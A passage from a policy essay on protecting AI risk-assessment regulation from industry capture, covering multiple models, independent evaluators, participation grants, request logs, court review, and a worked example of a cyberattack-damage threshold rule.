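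A postponement should have to meet the same conditions. The EU delayed its high-risk AI duties without changing what they require, and Basel's floor was delayed by several years in the same way. Jackson and colleagues conclude that progress in AI risk modelling will depend on institutions that can maintain and update the models over time. These institutions need permanent budgets, because a legislature can also stop revisions by not funding them.

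### Several models and separate roles

Using several models makes it less useful to control any one of them. From 2010 to 2016, American officials averaged the results of three climate models to estimate the social cost of carbon. Averaging protected the estimate from the quirks of a single damage function but not from the choice of discount rate, because officials applied the same rates to all three models.

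AI assessors could model an attack both as a chain of steps and as a Bayesian network, which links events and gives each one a probability that depends on the events before it. Jackson and colleagues compare the two approaches and point out that networks can represent how later steps depend on earlier ones, which simply multiplying the probabilities of the steps often fails to do. But if both models used estimates from the same panel of experts, they would share the panel's mistakes.

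The rule for combining the models' results is another method choice. Suppose three models give yearly chances of a serious attack of 1%, 2% and 6%, and the law applies above 2.5%. The law applies if officials use the average, which is 3%, but not if they use the median, which is 2%. If a developer persuades officials to add two models that both give 0.5%, the average falls to 2% and the median to 1%. The law should therefore specify how to combine the results, and officials should have to justify each model they add or drop.

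Separating the people who write, run and pay for a test is better supported by evidence than most safeguards. In Gujarat, India, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues studied 473 of these factories. About half kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had a second team recheck some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited cut pollution.

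The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the payment, the assignment and the rechecks each contributed. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging a language model. Still, the experiment suggests that an AI rule should include all of these changes, whereas most current American proposals let the developer choose its evaluator. The evaluator also should not write the test, because it could favour one that only it can sell.

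### Public participation, records and courts

Some governments pay groups to represent the public in technical disputes. The EU does so on a small scale in its standards work. California's utilities regulator goes further and, since the 1980s, has made utilities repay consumer groups for the cost of taking part in a case if the groups contributed substantially to the decision. This pays for lawyers and experts who can challenge a utility's figures. But the groups must spend the money first, and the regulator they are trying to influence judges whether they deserve it back. An AI rule could require part of the cost to be paid in advance, from a fee on large developers, and require a different body to choose the groups.

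In the dispute over car emissions, records of contacts let campaigners compare carmakers' requests with the final rules. American advisory panels have to keep minutes and publish their papers, but this requirement does not cover private conversations between a company and the head of the agency. A log for a method of assessing AI risk would need to cover both officials and panels, and list who asked for which change and when. It should include requests from campaigners, evaluators and politicians as well as companies. Some people would still talk privately, but officials would take a greater risk by adopting a change that no log entry explained.

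Courts are meant to catch what the other safeguards miss, but often nobody has the right to sue. The scientists in *Young v. EPA* failed for this reason, as did the three cities that challenged Europe's road-test factor. GAO notes that American courts have either declined to judge whether a panel is balanced or deferred heavily to the agency. A Boston appeals court was more demanding in another case over the 2017 ban. Courthouse News reported the court's view that agencies must at least consider whether a limit on membership would increase the influence of special interests.

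Judges are also uncertain how to review a model. Wagner and colleagues describe a British dispute over crop spraying and an Australian one over pork. In each, a lower and a higher court took very different approaches to the same kind of risk assessment. Judges are better equipped to check whether officials gave reasons and answered the main objections, as the D.C. Circuit did. An AI statute could limit review to those questions, set a deadline for the ruling, and name who may sue, such as rival developers, state governments and recognised public interest groups.

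### A rule on AI-enabled cyberattack

Suppose a law requires developers to estimate how much damage a new model would add each year by helping attackers break into computer networks. A model that would add more than $50 million may not go on sale until better safeguards bring the figure down. The safeguards could look like this:

| Safeguard | Provision in the rule | Pressure that remains |
|---|---|---|
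| Advisers | Nine members from outside nominees, staggered nine-year terms | Influence over the bodies that nominate |
| Forecasting office | Publishes the attack figures that everyone must use | Budget cuts |
| Baseline | Written into the statute | The legislature can change it |
| Floor | Counted damage is at least 70% of a standard formula's result | Lobbying over the formula |
| Revision | New data every quarter; new equations once a year | Requests for delay |
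| Several models | Two, averaged, with separate experts for each | Assumptions that both share |
| Separate roles | Public body writes the test, assigned evaluator runs it, common fund pays | Developer still controls access to the model |
| Participation and records | Advance grants; log of every request | Private conversations |
| Courts | Review of reasons, with a six-month limit | Lawsuits brought to cause delay |

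Factor Analysis of Information Risk, a common approach in cybersecurity, estimates risk from how often attackers try, how often they succeed and how much each success costs. Jackson and colleagues warn that such methods assume human attackers whose behaviour is fairly stable. An evaluator would therefore have to estimate how an AI model changes each factor.

| Situation | Serious attempts a year | Chance of success | Expected damage |
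|---|---|---|---|
| No advanced AI | 100 | 2% | $100 million |
| Models already on sale | 150 | 2.4% | $180 million |
| New model as well | 160 | 2.5% | $200 million |

The new model passes when compared with the models already on sale, because it adds $20 million in yearly damage, but it fails when compared with a world without advanced AI, because total damage is $100 million higher than it would be in that world. The first baseline has the same fault as the Senate's, since ten releases in a row could each add $20 million and pass while yearly damage rose by $200 million.

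The statute could instead compare every model with the situation on the day the law took effect. If that baseline was $180 million, the first two releases would pass and the third would fail, because it would bring the total to $60 million above the baseline. The third developer could fairly complain that it was being penalized for the first two releases. But who bears that burden is a political decision, so legislators should settle it in the statute rather than leave it to an evaluator.

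The floor protects against a low estimate. If the standard formula, which uses only scores on common hacking tests, puts the added damage at $90 million, the rule counts at least $63 million, even if the evaluator's own figure is $20 million. The developer would then have to strengthen its safeguards. The evaluator may have been right, in which case the floor delays a model that was safe enough. A legislature therefore has to decide how many such delays it will accept in return for protection against estimates biased low.

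Some of these safeguards conflict. Quarterly data keep the estimate current, but a developer may plan a model over more than one quarter. If serious attempts double while it is training the model, a design that would have added $40 million now adds $80 million. Freezing the whole method would give the developer certainty but repeat the mistake of the mortgage test. A compromise is to fix the equations for a year while still updating the attack data every quarter, so that developers know how the regulator will calculate the result but not exactly what it will be. Court review creates a similar conflict. If a developer could sue over every quarterly update, it could keep old data in use for months, so only new equations and decisions about particular models should be open to challenge.

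Openness also conflicts with security, because publishing a full risk model would show attackers which steps defenders find hardest to stop. Jackson and colleagues favour tiered disclosure, in which different readers see different amounts of detail. The public could see the equations and the total, while the panel and approved researchers see each step. But only a small group would then have full access, and a developer would know whom to persuade.

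The hardest conflict is between independence and expertise. A strict ban on ties to developers, evaluators and campaign groups would leave few experts on AI-enabled hacking eligible to serve, and a ban on ties to only one of these groups would bias the panel, as EPA's ban did.

American ethics rules for advisory panels offer a middle course. A chemist from a drug company may advise on standards for all vaccine trials, but university employees may not help evaluate their own university. Under similar rules, an OpenAI engineer could advise on how to count attack attempts but not on the assessment of an OpenAI model. This works only if the general question affects the adviser's employer in much the same way as its rivals. That is plausible in a large industry such as pharmaceuticals, but much less so among a handful of frontier developers, because the choice between two ways of scoring a hacking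 test may determine which company's model goes on sale.
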